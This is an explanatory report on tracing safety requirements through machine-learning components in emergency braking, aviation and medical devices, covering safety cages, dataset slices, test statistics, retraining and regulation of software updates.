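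Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety argument templates for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, and listed unclear traceability as one reason to doubt such an argument. Developers can link a requirement to training data, settings and test cases, but not to the parts of the network that fulfil it. They can therefore show only that the network handles particular examples, not every case the requirement covers. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest more testing, and requirements that state more clearly what the system can and cannot detect. They accept that these steps only reduce the doubt, and that narrower requirements may make the system less useful.

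*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) concludes that a learned model cannot meet the traceability objectives of DO-178C, the aviation software standard. This does not matter at level D, where tracing can stop at the high-level requirements. But level D is for software whose failure would have only minor effects, so the exception would not help with a function as critical as emergency braking.

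Car engineers run into the same problem. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) reports on seven group interviews with 19 people from five companies. Seven of the 19 raised traceability, in four of the interviews. One said that when a finished function misses its target, it is hard to find the module responsible, because each module may work alone but behave strangely when combined with another. The count doesn't measure how common the problem is, since people in a group may agree without speaking, and the researchers recruited partly through their own contacts. About 90% of participants discussed the related difficulty of breaking requirements down.

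### A monitor around the network

In a short paper in *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (Antoniol, Cleland-Huang and colleagues, 2017), Markus Borg, Cristofer Englund and Boris Durán proposed research into three places where a trace could end if it cannot end in a line of code: a "safety cage" around the network, a version of the network that people can interpret, and the examples that developers use to train and test it.

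A safety cage is a monitor that checks the network's input or output before the car acts on it. It might reject a "pedestrian" who is four metres tall or hovers above the road. Programmers can write such rules as ordinary code, so an engineer can trace a requirement to them and run both checks for gaps. However, a monitor that receives only the network's output can't detect a missed pedestrian, because there is nothing to reject. It would need a second source of information, such as radar. If the car then braked for everything on the radar, the false alarms that the network was supposed to prevent would return.

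In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues tested a cage on SMIRK, an automatic emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. When the radar finds an object less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, the cage checks that the image resembles the training data and that the detection obeys simple rules, such as that a pedestrian must be on the ground. The table shows results on images the developers had not used.

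| | Network alone | Network with cage |
|---|---|---|
| False detections within 80 m (158,066 images) | 330 | 23 |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m (92,592 images) | 165 | 2,927 |

The cage rejected every cube and pyramid that the network had mistaken for a person, but it also rejected many people. SMIRK still met its requirement, which allows misses in up to 7% of images within 50 metres. The team had reason to worry about false alarms, because a driver can brake for a pedestrian the system misses but can do little when the car brakes by itself.

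The improvement came with 2,762 additional misses from the cage, 2,546 of them in the category for male pedestrians, which excluded children. The only man in the test data was a construction worker. The training data contained two men in other clothes, and in an earlier test the cage had caused almost no extra misses for a man in business-casual clothes. So the cage probably rejected the worker because of his clothes. An investigator relying on a results table with a row for "male pedestrians" would look for the wrong cause.

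SMIRK's cage also has a rule that an object rejected once stays rejected, whatever later images show. This is reasonable in a simulator that never has more than one object in view. On a real road, it would resemble `suppress_repeat_brake`. If the cage wrongly rejected a worker in one image, the car would not brake for him in the next. An engineer can find this rule in the code. But the part of the cage that decides whether an image is unfamiliar is itself a neural network, so tracing a requirement into it is as hard as tracing one into the learned component the cage monitors.

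### A readable copy of the network

Engineers can also train a simpler model, such as a decision tree, to imitate the network. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, which an engineer can read and compare with SR-15. A question such as "Is the object upright?" would show that the network may miss somebody who has fallen over.

The car runs the network, not the tree that copies it. If the tree gives the same answer as the network on 99% of a million images, the two disagree on 10,000. If 5,000 of the million images show pedestrians at night, the disagreements could include all 5,000. A copy is least reliable in rare situations, which are often the ones that matter after an accident.

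Another approach is to look inside the network. Aravantinos and Diehl considered linking each weight to the images that had influenced it most, but rejected the idea because nobody could interpret the role of a single neuron. Researchers have made progress since. In 2025 a team at Anthropic, an AI company, built a partly readable substitute for one of its language models and used it to trace the steps between a question and an answer. They reported that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each trace explains only one answer, but to link SR-15 to the inside of a network, an engineer would need an explanation that holds for all pedestrians at night.

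### The examples it learned from

Third, developers can trace the requirement to data. They can identify every image, label and setting, so they can build a complete chain. The table shows one for SR-15, with invented details.

| Artifact | Example | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | SR-15: detect 99.5% of pedestrians within 40 m at night | Whether anybody asked for detection at night |
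| Data specification | Production camera; lit and unlit roads; wet and dry; adults and children | Whether the plan included unlit, wet roads |
| Dataset slices | 24,000 night images, of which 300 show unlit, wet roads | Whether the carmaker collected what it planned |
| Labelling rules | Mark every pedestrian, including partly hidden ones; two people label each image | What counted as a correct answer |
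| Training run | Digest of the dataset; architecture; settings; random seed; software versions | Which data and settings produced the network |
| Weights | File with a digest that begins e41a | Whether the car was running this network |
| Results per slice | 80 misses in 20,000 encounters, 50 of them on unlit, wet roads | Whether the weakness was visible before release |

A dataset slice is a subset of the data that shares a stated condition. An encounter here is one pedestrian passing through the camera's view, however many images that produces. The network detected 99.6% of pedestrians overall, so it appears to meet SR-15. But only 1,000 of the encounters took place on unlit, wet roads, and in those it detected 95%. Whether it meets SR-15 depends on whether the requirement applies to every slice or only to the average. The carmaker never specified which, and the question would not have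 come up without a slice for unlit, wet roads.

Choosing the slices is therefore a design decision. Aravantinos and Diehl give the example of a requirement to recognise obstacles in an urban context. If every image comes from a city, an engineer can link them all to the requirement without justifying any of them. They propose an extra artifact, a "domain coverage model", that divides the city into parts such as one-way streets and roundabouts. A part is too broad to be useful if it has too many images and too narrow to fill if it has too few, but they don't say how many is too many. The model can also expose misunderstandings about the requirement, such as disagreement over whether a highway inside the city limits counts as urban. But it can include only situations that somebody has thought of, so a team that forgot people crossing outside crosswalks, as Uber did, would have no slice for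 them.

SMIRK has a matrix that links 12 requirements for its learned component to 19 requirements for its data. A mark means that the data requirement at least partly addresses the component requirement. The matrix has no column for a 20th data requirement, which demands examples without pedestrians. The team found that adding such examples was essential to teach the network to distinguish people from simple shapes. The omission did no harm because the examples exist, but it shows that careful researchers can leave a gap in a small matrix.

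Writing the data specification is also hard. A participant in the study by Habibullah and colleagues could estimate from a function's requirements how accurate the system had to be. The developers would then have to translate that accuracy into a data requirement to work out how precisely people had to label the images, and things easily get lost between these steps. Another participant said that small errors in sensors, data or labels can badly degrade the whole system.

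Labelling mistakes can hide failures as well as cause them. SMIRK's rules require a box around the whole pedestrian that is at most 10% larger in any dimension than the tightest possible box. A script can draw this box from the pedestrian's position in the simulator. Real images need human labellers, and one participant in Habibullah and colleagues' study suspected that labellers were less accurate on images taken on rainy nights. If a labeller and the network both miss a pedestrian in a test image, the test counts the network's answer as correct.

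Engineers and investigators can trace a few numbers in a learned component from requirement to result, much as they can trace the 1.4 seconds in SR-12. SMIRK's network gives each detection a confidence score, and the system ignores any detection that scores below 0.448. The team chose this threshold using development data, to meet a requirement of at most one false detection per 1,000 images. On the later test data, the network alone produced about two per 1,000, and the system met the limit only with the cage.

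None of these links shows why the developers chose one architecture over another. Developers mostly choose by trial and error, so Aravantinos and Diehl suggest linking each version to its predecessor and to a score that shows the improvement. They admit that a developer could submit only the last version and claim to have succeeded at the first attempt. Suppliers may also object, because the history could reveal their production secrets.

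Aravantinos and Diehl published their paper with the reviews from SAFECOMP, a computer safety conference that had rejected it. One reviewer objected that linking requirements to training data gives no confidence that the network will fulfil them. The objection is correct, because the links record what data the developers trained the network on, and only tests can establish what it does.

### What do a thousand clean tests prove?

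Suppose the carmaker tests the network on 1,000 encounters at night and it misses nobody. Its true miss rate could still be above zero. If the network misses each pedestrian with probability p, and the tests are independent, the probability of no misses in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce a clean run only 5% of the time:

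(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

For n = 1,000, the bound is 0.3%. SR-15 allows 0.5%, so the network passes. But a 0.3% miss rate would still mean 300 misses in 100,000 encounters. To show a rate below one in a million, the carmaker would need three million encounters without a miss.

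The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, which is rarely true. A camera records many images per second, and consecutive images are nearly identical. If the 1,000 test images come from 50 recordings, and the network detects the pedestrian in either all or none of the images from each recording, there are effectively only 50 tests. The bound then rises to about 5.8%, and the carmaker can no longer claim to meet SR-15.

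SMIRK's final test set has more than 200,000 images of pedestrians, but they come from about 1,850 simulated scenes with only three human figures: a woman in business clothes, a child and the construction worker. If the network's performance depends on a person's appearance, the relevant sample size is closer to three than to 200,000. Even a perfect result on three randomly chosen people would only rule out miss rates above 63%, at 95% confidence.

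A test also loses independence when developers reuse it. A network with a miss rate of 0.3% has a 5% chance of passing 1,000 tests without a miss. If a team tests 20 such networks and their results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. Networks tested on the same images tend to fail on the same ones, so the real figure is probably lower, but the team can no longer use the 3/n rule for the version it picks. Aravantinos and Diehl therefore keep the final test set for a single use after the developers stop making changes. For SMIRK, engineers from a company that had not helped develop the network ran the final tests. A trace should record how many times a team has used a test set, because an investigator can't tell from the result.

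Test data must also represent the conditions in which people will use the car. One participant in Habibullah and colleagues' study found it difficult to collect images with animals, and others had trouble gathering enough data on rare, dangerous situations. In SMIRK's simulator, every child is a boy and every road worker is a man. The bound applies only to encounters like those in the test, so 1,000 tests without a failure in a dry city provide almost no evidence about performance on a country road in the rain.

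### What SMIRK passed

Borg and colleagues designed SMIRK for very easy conditions: clear daylight, a rural road, a speed limit of 70 km/h, and no more than one pedestrian. Its safety case still needed 34 kinds of artifact and 185 gigabytes of data. The network and its cage met every requirement, and because the whole case is public, outsiders can examine what those results mean.

One requirement for SMIRK is to identify pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93%. Borg and colleagues record that they took this figure from an example in the guidance they followed, and they confirmed in tests that SMIRK could reach it. This is better documentation than the minutes behind the invented figure of 1.4 seconds, but it shows that 93% was achievable without explaining why it was safe enough.

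The system tests included 25 scenarios with a pedestrian. SMIRK began to brake in all of them, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two. In one, a woman 20 metres away ran towards the car at 3 metres per second while it was travelling at 16 metres per second. A car braking at 9 metres per second squared would have stopped after 14.2 metres and 1.8 seconds, while the woman ran 5.3 metres, leaving about half a metre between them. The simulated car hit her at 15.99 metres per second, so its brakes probably acted late or hardly at all. The scenario still counted as a pass, because the test required only that SMIRK start braking. T-31 has a similar weakness, since it measures the delay before a braking request and not whether the car stops.

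The team had more trouble recording who had done the work. Its industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names anywhere that might suggest liability, and Borg and colleagues warn that legal discussions can halt such a project. They therefore largely removed the links between partners and their contributions, which they accept weakens their research. SMIRK runs only in a simulator and cannot hurt anyone, so a company that makes real cars would have much more reason to want those links removed.

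### Following one image through training

Most training records identify a dataset as a whole. After an accident, an investigator may want to know whether the network learned from a particular image, such as one with a missing label. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (Chen, Liu and Fayek, 2026) presents FG-Trac, a tool that keeps training records for every example.

FG-Trac logs whether each example was for training or testing, when the training program used it, and which version of the model it affected. It combines the digests of these entries into a single digest and stores that on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can secretly change. An auditor can then detect later changes to the log.

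Chen and colleagues first tested FG-Trac on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles. The network classified 76.4% of test images correctly without FG-Trac and 76.2% with it. They then tested it on two collections of brain scans, from 871 and 582 people.

| | CIFAR-10 | Brain scans, 871 people | Brain scans, 582 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per pass through the data, without FG-Trac | 9.31 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
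| With FG-Trac | 9.47 | 1.31 | 0.83 |
| Increase | under 2% | 2.5 times | 2.9 times |
| Size of the log | 1.2 GB | 1.1 GB | 0.5 GB |

FG-Trac slows training but hardly changes how fast the finished model responds, so it would not delay a car's brakes. The log grows in proportion to the number of examples. At the CIFAR-10 rate, a carmaker with ten million images would need about 200 gigabytes, which is inexpensive to store. In all the experiments, Chen and colleagues could reconstruct the full history of every example, and the digests matched. But FG-Trac doesn't protect against a company that switches off the logging or leaves out an image before the digest reaches the blockchain.

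FG-Trac also estimates how much each training example influenced a particular answer. It uses gradients, which are lists of how much the error on one example would change if each weight increased slightly. At several saved stages of training, called checkpoints, it multiplies the gradient of a training example by the gradient of the example under investigation, entry by entry, and adds up the results:

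influence of j on i = Σ (gradient of i · gradient of j), summed over the checkpoints

Suppose an imaginary network has two weights and one checkpoint. The gradient for the pedestrian it missed is (2, −1). The gradient for training image A is (3, 1), so the image's influence is 2 × 3 + (−1) × 1 = 5. The gradient for training image B is (−1, 2), so its influence is 2 × (−1) + (−1) × 2 = −4. Adjusting the weights to fit image A would also have reduced the error on the missed pedestrian, while fitting image B would have increased it.

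In the CIFAR-10 test, a photograph of a deer had strongly positive scores for other deer (up to about 12) and slightly negative scores for some frogs, cats and horses (about −1.6). This is the pattern one would expect if the scores are meaningful, but it only checks plausibility on one photograph. Chen and colleagues did not report removing high-scoring images and retraining to see whether the answers changed.

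That experiment is the counterfactual test an investigator would need. Image B caused the miss, in the but-for sense, only if a network trained without it would have detected the pedestrian. If the dataset contains a thousand images like B, removing one will probably change nothing, and the investigator faces the same difficulty as with the mistyped threshold and the worn brakes. Training also involves chance, so if two networks are trained on identical data with different random seeds, one may detect a hard-to-recognize pedestrian that the other misses. An investigator would have to retrain the network several times with and without a whole group of images, which is expensive for a large network.

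A more basic limitation is that the method can score only the images in the dataset. If a network misses a pedestrian with an umbrella because no training image showed one, the highest-scoring images may be of lampposts or parked vans. An investigator could still use the scores to decide where to look, and might find a batch of wrongly labelled images, for instance. But counting the images of pedestrians with umbrellas would be quicker and more informative.

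### What standards and regulators ask for

SMIRK's team followed *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York. AMLAS has six stages:

1. Define what the safety case for the learned component must cover.
2. Derive safety requirements for the component from those of the whole system.
3. Specify the data, collect it and check it.
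4. Train the model and test it internally.
5. Verify it on data that has not influenced training in any way.
6. Install it in the system and test the whole.

The 34 artifacts include logs of how developers generated the data, trained the model and verified it, so a project that follows AMLAS has most of the chain described above. AMLAS is voluntary guidance. According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), it applies to models that learn offline from labelled examples and always bases the safety requirements on the model's performance and robustness. A carmaker could therefore follow every stage and still set too low a performance target.

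ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, but a network that misses an unfamiliar pedestrian may be working as its developers built it. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from a function that works as intended but isn't good enough. In December 2024 ISO added ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification (a step below a full international standard) specifically for AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for the AI from those of the vehicle, specify and check their datasets, argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and keep monitoring the system on the road.

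The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) first issued usable guidance for what it calls Level 1 applications, in which the software assists a person. A second edition in March 2024 added Level 2, in which people and software work as a team. In the guidance, EASA asks applicants to trace data from its origin through each step of processing. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency is now moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation.

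EUROCAE, which worked with RTCA on DO-178C, is also developing a process standard for learned components with SAE International, a US engineering association. The standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, gives guidelines for developing aircraft systems that contain machine learning and for assuring their safety. The two organisations set up a joint committee in 2019. A draft was open for comment from 1 August to mid-September 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). At that time the committee aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE plans to publish supporting information in June 2027, along with an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards instead of from labelled examples.

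## How can traces stay true when software changes often?

When a carmaker releases new braking software every month, some of its trace records go out of date each time, and someone has to work out which ones still apply.

### Changing one number

For conventional code, engineers do this with impact analysis, following the trace links from whatever they want to change. Suppose the carmaker accepts that 1.4 seconds is too short on a wet road and raises the threshold in SR-12 to 1.8 seconds for release 4.4. An engineer marks every link to SR-12 as suspect, which means that nobody should rely on it until a reviewer has checked it. The engineer's list might look like this:

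| Artifact | What to review or change | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| SG-1 | Whether a car that meets the new SR-12 stops in time in the rain | Stopping distance on a wet track |
| Assumption behind SR-12 | The deceleration the car must manage falls from about 6.7 to 5.1 metres per second squared | Nothing |
| `decide_brake` | The threshold | The function by itself, just above and below 1.8 seconds |
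| T-31 | The starting point of the timing | The rewritten T-31 |
| R-31 | Withdraw it as evidence for release 4.4 | Replace it with a new result |
| SR-15 | Whether the network recognises pedestrians early enough | Recognition time |

T-31 needs rewriting because the old version would still pass if the programmer forgot to change the threshold.

SR-15, the requirement to detect pedestrians at night, is easy to overlook because it has no direct link to SR-12. Both come from SG-1, so the engineer has to trace SR-12 up to SG-1 and then down to SR-15. SG-1 protects pedestrians who have been in view for at least two seconds. The old threshold gave the network 0.6 seconds to recognise such a pedestrian before the car needed to brake, and the new one gives it only 0.2 seconds. SR-15 specifies how many pedestrians the software must detect, but not how fast. If recognition takes half a second, the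 software can't request braking until the pedestrian is 1.5 seconds away, and a car travelling at 60 km/h on a wet road still hits the pedestrian at about 10 km/h. The carmaker therefore needs a new requirement for how fast the network recognises pedestrians if its change to `decide_brake` is to work.

The list also omits `suppress_repeat_brake`, which has no trace links. With a higher threshold, the car brakes more often, and each time it does, the software ignores new requests for three seconds. The engineer can find this function with a code analysis tool that lists every function using the output of `decide_brake`. Trace links record what people intended, while these dependencies come from the program itself, so a careful impact analysis uses both. The analysis also has to cover the inputs of the changed function, which Boeing's assessors left out for MCAS.

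The list of artifacts to review can grow quickly. If every artifact leads to four others, following the links for three steps can add 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 artifacts. Engineers usually stop following a path when they reach an artifact that doesn't need to change. They should record who decided to stop and why, because a later investigator can't otherwise tell that decision from an oversight.

The work lets the carmaker keep using its other test results. If the code for the driver warnings has the same digest in releases 4.3 and 4.4, and nothing it depends on has changed, its old results still apply.

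### Why retraining defeats impact analysis

Suppose the carmaker wants to improve the network that detected only 95% of pedestrians on unlit, wet roads. It adds 5,000 images of such roads to the dataset and trains the network again. Training on any image adjusts the same set of weights, so nearly every weight may change. Engineers cannot identify the weights that handle lit roads and check that they stayed the same. The carmaker therefore has to repeat the tests for every requirement on the network's behaviour, including those it did not mean to affect.

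The invented results below show what can go wrong.

| Encounters at night | Number | Misses before | Misses after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlit, wet roads | 1,000 | 50 | 4 |
| Children on lit roads | 2,000 | 5 | 25 |
| All others | 17,000 | 25 | 21 |
| Total | 20,000 | 80 | 50 |

The detection rate rises from 99.6% to 99.75% overall, and from 95% to 99.6% on unlit, wet roads. But for children on lit roads it falls from 99.75% to 98.75%, below the 99.5% that SR-15 requires. A carmaker that repeated only the tests on unlit, wet roads would miss this drop and release the network as an improvement.

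Machine learning researchers use the term "negative flip" for a case that the old network got right and the new one gets wrong. After a car hits a pedestrian, an investigator can look for a negative flip by running both networks on the recorded images. If the old network detects the pedestrian and the new one doesn't, the update may have caused the crash, even if it made the car safer on average. The carmaker has to keep the old weights for this comparison.

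Repeating the tests takes a lot of data. The carmaker needs about 600 independent encounters without a miss to show that the miss rate in one slice is at most 0.5%, by the 3/n rule for tests without a failure. Testing 20 slices takes 12,000 encounters. If the carmaker retrains every month, it needs 144,000 encounters a year, because the rule requires fresh test data each time.

Freezing most of the network's layers and retraining only the last few doesn't solve the problem, because every output still depends on the retrained layers.

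Impact analysis remains useful for the parts of the system around the network. SMIRK's developers chose its confidence threshold of 0.448 for one network, and after retraining, the same score may correspond to a different error rate. The safety cage may also need updating, because it compares images with the training data. If the developers have linked the weights file to the threshold and the safety cage, an engineer can find both.

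### Which version was the car running?

An update doesn't reach every car on the same day, because some owners postpone it and some cars are parked out of range. The table gives an invented timeline for one car.

| Time | Event | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | The carmaker publishes release 4.4 | Release notes |
| 4 September | The car downloads it | Server log |
| 5 September, 17:40 | The car hits a pedestrian | Event record with digest 7c1e |
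| 5 September, 23:10 | The car installs release 4.4 in the police yard | Update log in the car |

The event record contains the digest of release 4.3, which identifies the software the car was running when it crashed. An investigator who went by the release notes, the server log or the version in the car the next morning would probably conclude that it was running release 4.4. Without the digest in the event record, the investigator would have to work out the release from the car's update log, if the car kept one.

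Requirements have versions too. The supplier built release 4.3 to the previous revision of SR-12, but by September the requirements database contains a new revision with a threshold of 1.8 seconds. The car requested braking at 1.4 seconds, which would violate the new revision but complied with the previous one. The investigator needs the manifest of release 4.3 to find the right revision, and can then ask why the older threshold was too low.

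A single version number may not describe the whole car. If the camera, the braking software and the brake controller each have four possible versions, there are 64 possible combinations, and the carmaker may have tested only a few. An update that fails halfway could leave a car with an untested combination.

The timeline also raises the question of whether the carmaker should have delivered the fix sooner. Under the EU's product liability rules, it can be liable for a missing update.

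### An audited update process for cars

UN Regulation 156 sets rules for vehicle software updates in the countries that apply it, including the EU's members and the UK but not the United States. In these countries, an authority must approve each type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. Under older regulations, the authority mainly tests the vehicle. Under Regulation 156, it audits the manufacturer's processes and interviews staff, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a guidance page from the UK's authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency. In the EU, the regulation has also applied since 7 July 2026 to new complete vehicles of already approved types if the manufacturer updates their approved characteristics after registration.

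The original rules are in *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, and its Spanish edition, *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas* (2021). A manufacturer that passes the audit receives a certificate valid for up to three years, which the authority can withdraw if the manufacturer stops following the rules.

The regulation makes a form of impact analysis compulsory. For every update, the manufacturer must identify which other systems depend on the updated one. It must also assess and record:

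- whether the update affects any system that the authority has approved;
- whether it adds, changes or enables a function that was absent or disabled at approval;
- whether the existing test results still cover the vehicle;
- whether it affects any other system that the vehicle needs for safe operation.

For a retrained network, the manufacturer can't assume that the existing results still apply. It has to test the new network to find out.

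The manufacturer must also document each update's purpose, the configuration before and after it, and the vehicles it is for. It must confirm that the update has passed its tests and is compatible with each vehicle's last known configuration. That configuration may be out of date, because a garage may have replaced a computer since the car last reported to the manufacturer.

Regulation 156 also introduced an identifier called the RXSWIN, for "RX software identification number". The X stands for the number of another UN regulation, such as 152 for emergency braking in passenger cars. The manufacturer assigns one RXSWIN to all the software that matters for approval under that regulation, and anyone with a suitable reader can get it from the car's diagnostic port. Under the 2021 text, manufacturers could declare ordinary software versions instead. The first major set of amendments, the 01 series,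 made the RXSWIN mandatory, according to the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs. The United Nations' *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU n° 156* (2026) gives 4 June 2026 as the date the amendments became binding.

Other parts of the system are unfinished. In September 2026 a UN working party was still considering amendments to add RXSWIN provisions to the emergency braking regulation and others (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposed changes to GRVA/2026/27*). The carmakers' association OICA doubted that adding them to each regulation was worthwhile and feared circular references (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R156*, 2026).

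A crash investigator may not be able to tell two software releases apart by their RXSWIN. Under the 2021 text, the manufacturer has to change the RXSWIN only when a software change leads to a new or extended approval. If the carmaker decided that `suppress_repeat_brake` did not affect the approval, releases 4.2 and 4.3 could have the same RXSWIN. The investigator would then need the manufacturer's register, which lists the software versions behind each RXSWIN and data for checking their integrity, such as digests. Japan has asked whether even approval authorities in other countries can see this register, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Questions concerning RxSWIN procedures*. An injured pedestrian would probably need a court order to see it.

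The Vehicle Certification Agency names ISO 24089, published in 2023, as the closest standard to Regulation 156. The standard covers how a company organises its update work, the servers that deliver updates, the vehicle's ability to receive them, how engineers assemble an update package, and the campaign that sends it to a chosen group of vehicles. A carmaker can use ISO 24089 to build the processes that the authority audits.

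An audit of this kind is good evidence that a company asks the right questions before each update, but weaker evidence that it answers them correctly. When Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, it considered whether to revise its safety assessment and wrongly decided not to.

### Approving changes before anyone makes them

Medical device makers have another option in the United States. Normally, a maker that significantly changes an approved device has to make a new submission to the FDA, which is impractical for a company that wants to retrain a neural network every few months. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device, so that the maker can make the changes in the plan without a new submission each time.

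The FDA published its final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. It recommends three parts:

1. A description of the planned changes, specific enough for the maker to test each one.
2. A protocol for making them, which covers how the maker will collect data, retrain, evaluate performance and deliver updates.
3. An impact assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of the changes in combination.

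The changes should keep the device within its intended use, and the maker should show which parts of the protocol apply to each change.

Suppose an infusion pump uses a neural network to detect blocked tubes from pressure readings. The plan allows the maker to retrain the network on data from more hospitals if the retrained version detects at least 98% of blockages in each of three types of tube. After retraining, the network detects 99.1%, 98.6% and 97.2%. The average is above 98%, but the maker can't release this version under the plan because the third result is too low. The maker also couldn't use the plan to let the network set the dose, because that would be a new function with different risks.

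This approach suits retraining because the maker agrees with the FDA beforehand on the tests the new network must pass, and doesn't have to predict which weights will change. But a plan can test only for problems its authors expected. If retraining makes the pump slower to detect a blockage and the plan sets no time limit, the maker can follow the plan and still release a worse pump.

The plan also changes what an investigator has to look for, because the FDA approved a procedure and may never have seen the results for the version that failed. The maker's records have to show that this version came from a permitted change, that the maker followed the protocol, and that the network met every limit.

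Similarly, under the EU AI Act, if a high-risk system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. Regulation 156 has no equivalent, so a carmaker has to assess each update separately.

### Does the evidence belong to this release?

Frequent releases make it easy to approve one version on evidence from another, as the safety manager did with release 4.3. The release had to meet four conditions, which Azarang calls artifact continuity (the same file), behavioural continuity (the same configuration), evidence continuity (test results from that configuration) and authority continuity (approval by someone entitled to give it, after the evidence existed).

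A company can check these conditions automatically only if its tools record the right data. Azarang surveyed 47 delivery platforms, of which 20 are general platforms for building and releasing software and 27 are for AI models and agents. The table shows how many platforms record each item by default.

| Record | General platforms (20) | AI platforms (27) |
|---|---|---|
| Digest of the software or model file | 5 | 7 |
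| Who approved the release, and when | 13 | 8 |
| Origin of the build or model | 0 | 11 |
| Digest of the full behavioural configuration | 0 | 0 |

The last row matters most for AI systems, because their behaviour can change when the source code does not. Many AI platforms instead record version numbers, which can stay the same while the behaviour changes. On one platform, a customer can change the rules that decide which model answers a request, and the application keeps the same version. At the company whose failure prompted the study, the digests in the release manifest were correct, but the release name had been wrong for twelve releases in a row. Azarang also cites research on the largest public collection of AI models, where about 41% of weight changes appeared in neither the model's name nor its documentation.

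Azarang also checked 15 public projects. Outsiders could assess seven of them, and five of those had the attestations they promised. Most of the other eight published only source code on their release pages, so the finished programs that an attestation would cover were somewhere else. These projects may well have valid attestations that the study didn't look for.

Azarang used AI to grade the projects twice. The two rounds agreed on only 19 of 30 grades for what the evidence supported, although both found the same five successes. The study also didn't measure evidence continuity, the condition that release 4.3 failed most clearly.

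The sample consists of general software and AI tools, with no vehicles or medical devices, so its percentages are weak evidence about carmakers, whose update records are subject to audit. Carmakers can still use the method by comparing the digests in the test results, the approval and the car, and refusing to install a release if they differ. The digests would have to cover the network's weights and the braking thresholds as well as the source code.

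### Making a broken link stop the build

*ReqToCode* describes a way to put trace links into the program itself, so that ordinary programming tools can check them.

A generator reads the requirements database and creates a named element in the code for each requirement. The programmer who writes `decide_brake` refers to the element `SR_12`, and the author of T-31 does the same in the test. Code that refers to a missing name won't compile. If the carmaker deletes SR-12 from the database, the generator marks the element as outdated, which produces warnings wherever the code uses it. After a grace period, the generator removes the element, and the build fails until somebody removes or replaces every remaining reference.

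This works well for deleted requirements, but changed ones are more common. When the carmaker changes 1.4 to 1.8 in SR-12, the name stays the same and the old code still compiles. The tool therefore compares the dates when the requirement and the code last changed. If the requirement is newer, the tool warns that the code may be out of date. If the code is newer, it warns that somebody may have changed the behaviour without updating the requirement.

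A simple version of this check would warn about nearly every link, because one of the two dates is almost always later. For example, a programmer who corrects a spelling mistake in `decide_brake` would make the code look newer than SR-12 without touching the threshold. A better check would store a digest of the requirement's text from when a reviewer last compared it with the code. The link would become suspect when the text changed and stay suspect until somebody reviewed it again.

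The method can't find code that has no reference, so `suppress_repeat_brake` would compile without any warning. *ReqToCode* claims in one passage that code without a valid reference fails to build, but correctly includes this gap in its list of limitations. The only evidence from use is that the tool's developers apply it to their own software, so its value for a large company is untested.

### When an AI agent writes the citations

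AI agents can write code much faster than people can trace it. One response is to make the agent cite a requirement as it writes each line. *Citation Discipline in Spec-Driven Development* (Panda, 2026) tested this with two language models. Each model wrote Python programs under four conditions, three times for each task. In the first, it had to cite a requirement number on every non-trivial line. In the second, it received the same specification but wrote no citations. The other two conditions used different specification formats, also without citations.

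Panda then deliberately added errors to some programs, in the form of unrequested functions, unauthorised software libraries and needless optimisations. None of them made the ordinary tests fail. A simple program listed every requirement number in the code and flagged any missing from the specification.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM-5-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 20 | 50 |
| Programs in all four conditions | 240 | 600 |
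| Planted errors found, with citations | 86.4% | 88.0% |
| Planted errors found, without citations | 0% | 0% |
| False alarms on correct programs | 0 of 60 | 0 of 150 |
| Similarity between attempts, with citations | 0.535 | 0.510 |
| Similarity between attempts, without citations | 0.745 | 0.644 |

The detection rates are less impressive than they look, because the planted lines were supposed to cite invented requirement numbers, such as REQ-099.1.1, which is what the checking program looks for. The checker missed errors when the lines had no citation. The 0% detection rate for programs without citations was inevitable, because the checker had nothing to check. The results also list 100% detection for each of the three kinds of error, which is incompatible with an overall rate of 86% or 88%.

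The similarity scores, where 1 means identical code, may matter more for traceability. When the models had to cite requirements, their code varied more from one attempt to the next. Panda attributes this to the many possible places to put a citation, but the citations were in comments, which the comparison ignored. The code itself must have differed, for reasons the study doesn't establish. All the programs passed their tests. But if an agent rewrites a whole file to change one threshold, reviewers can no longer assume that the rest of the file behaves as before, a problem similar to the one retraining creates.

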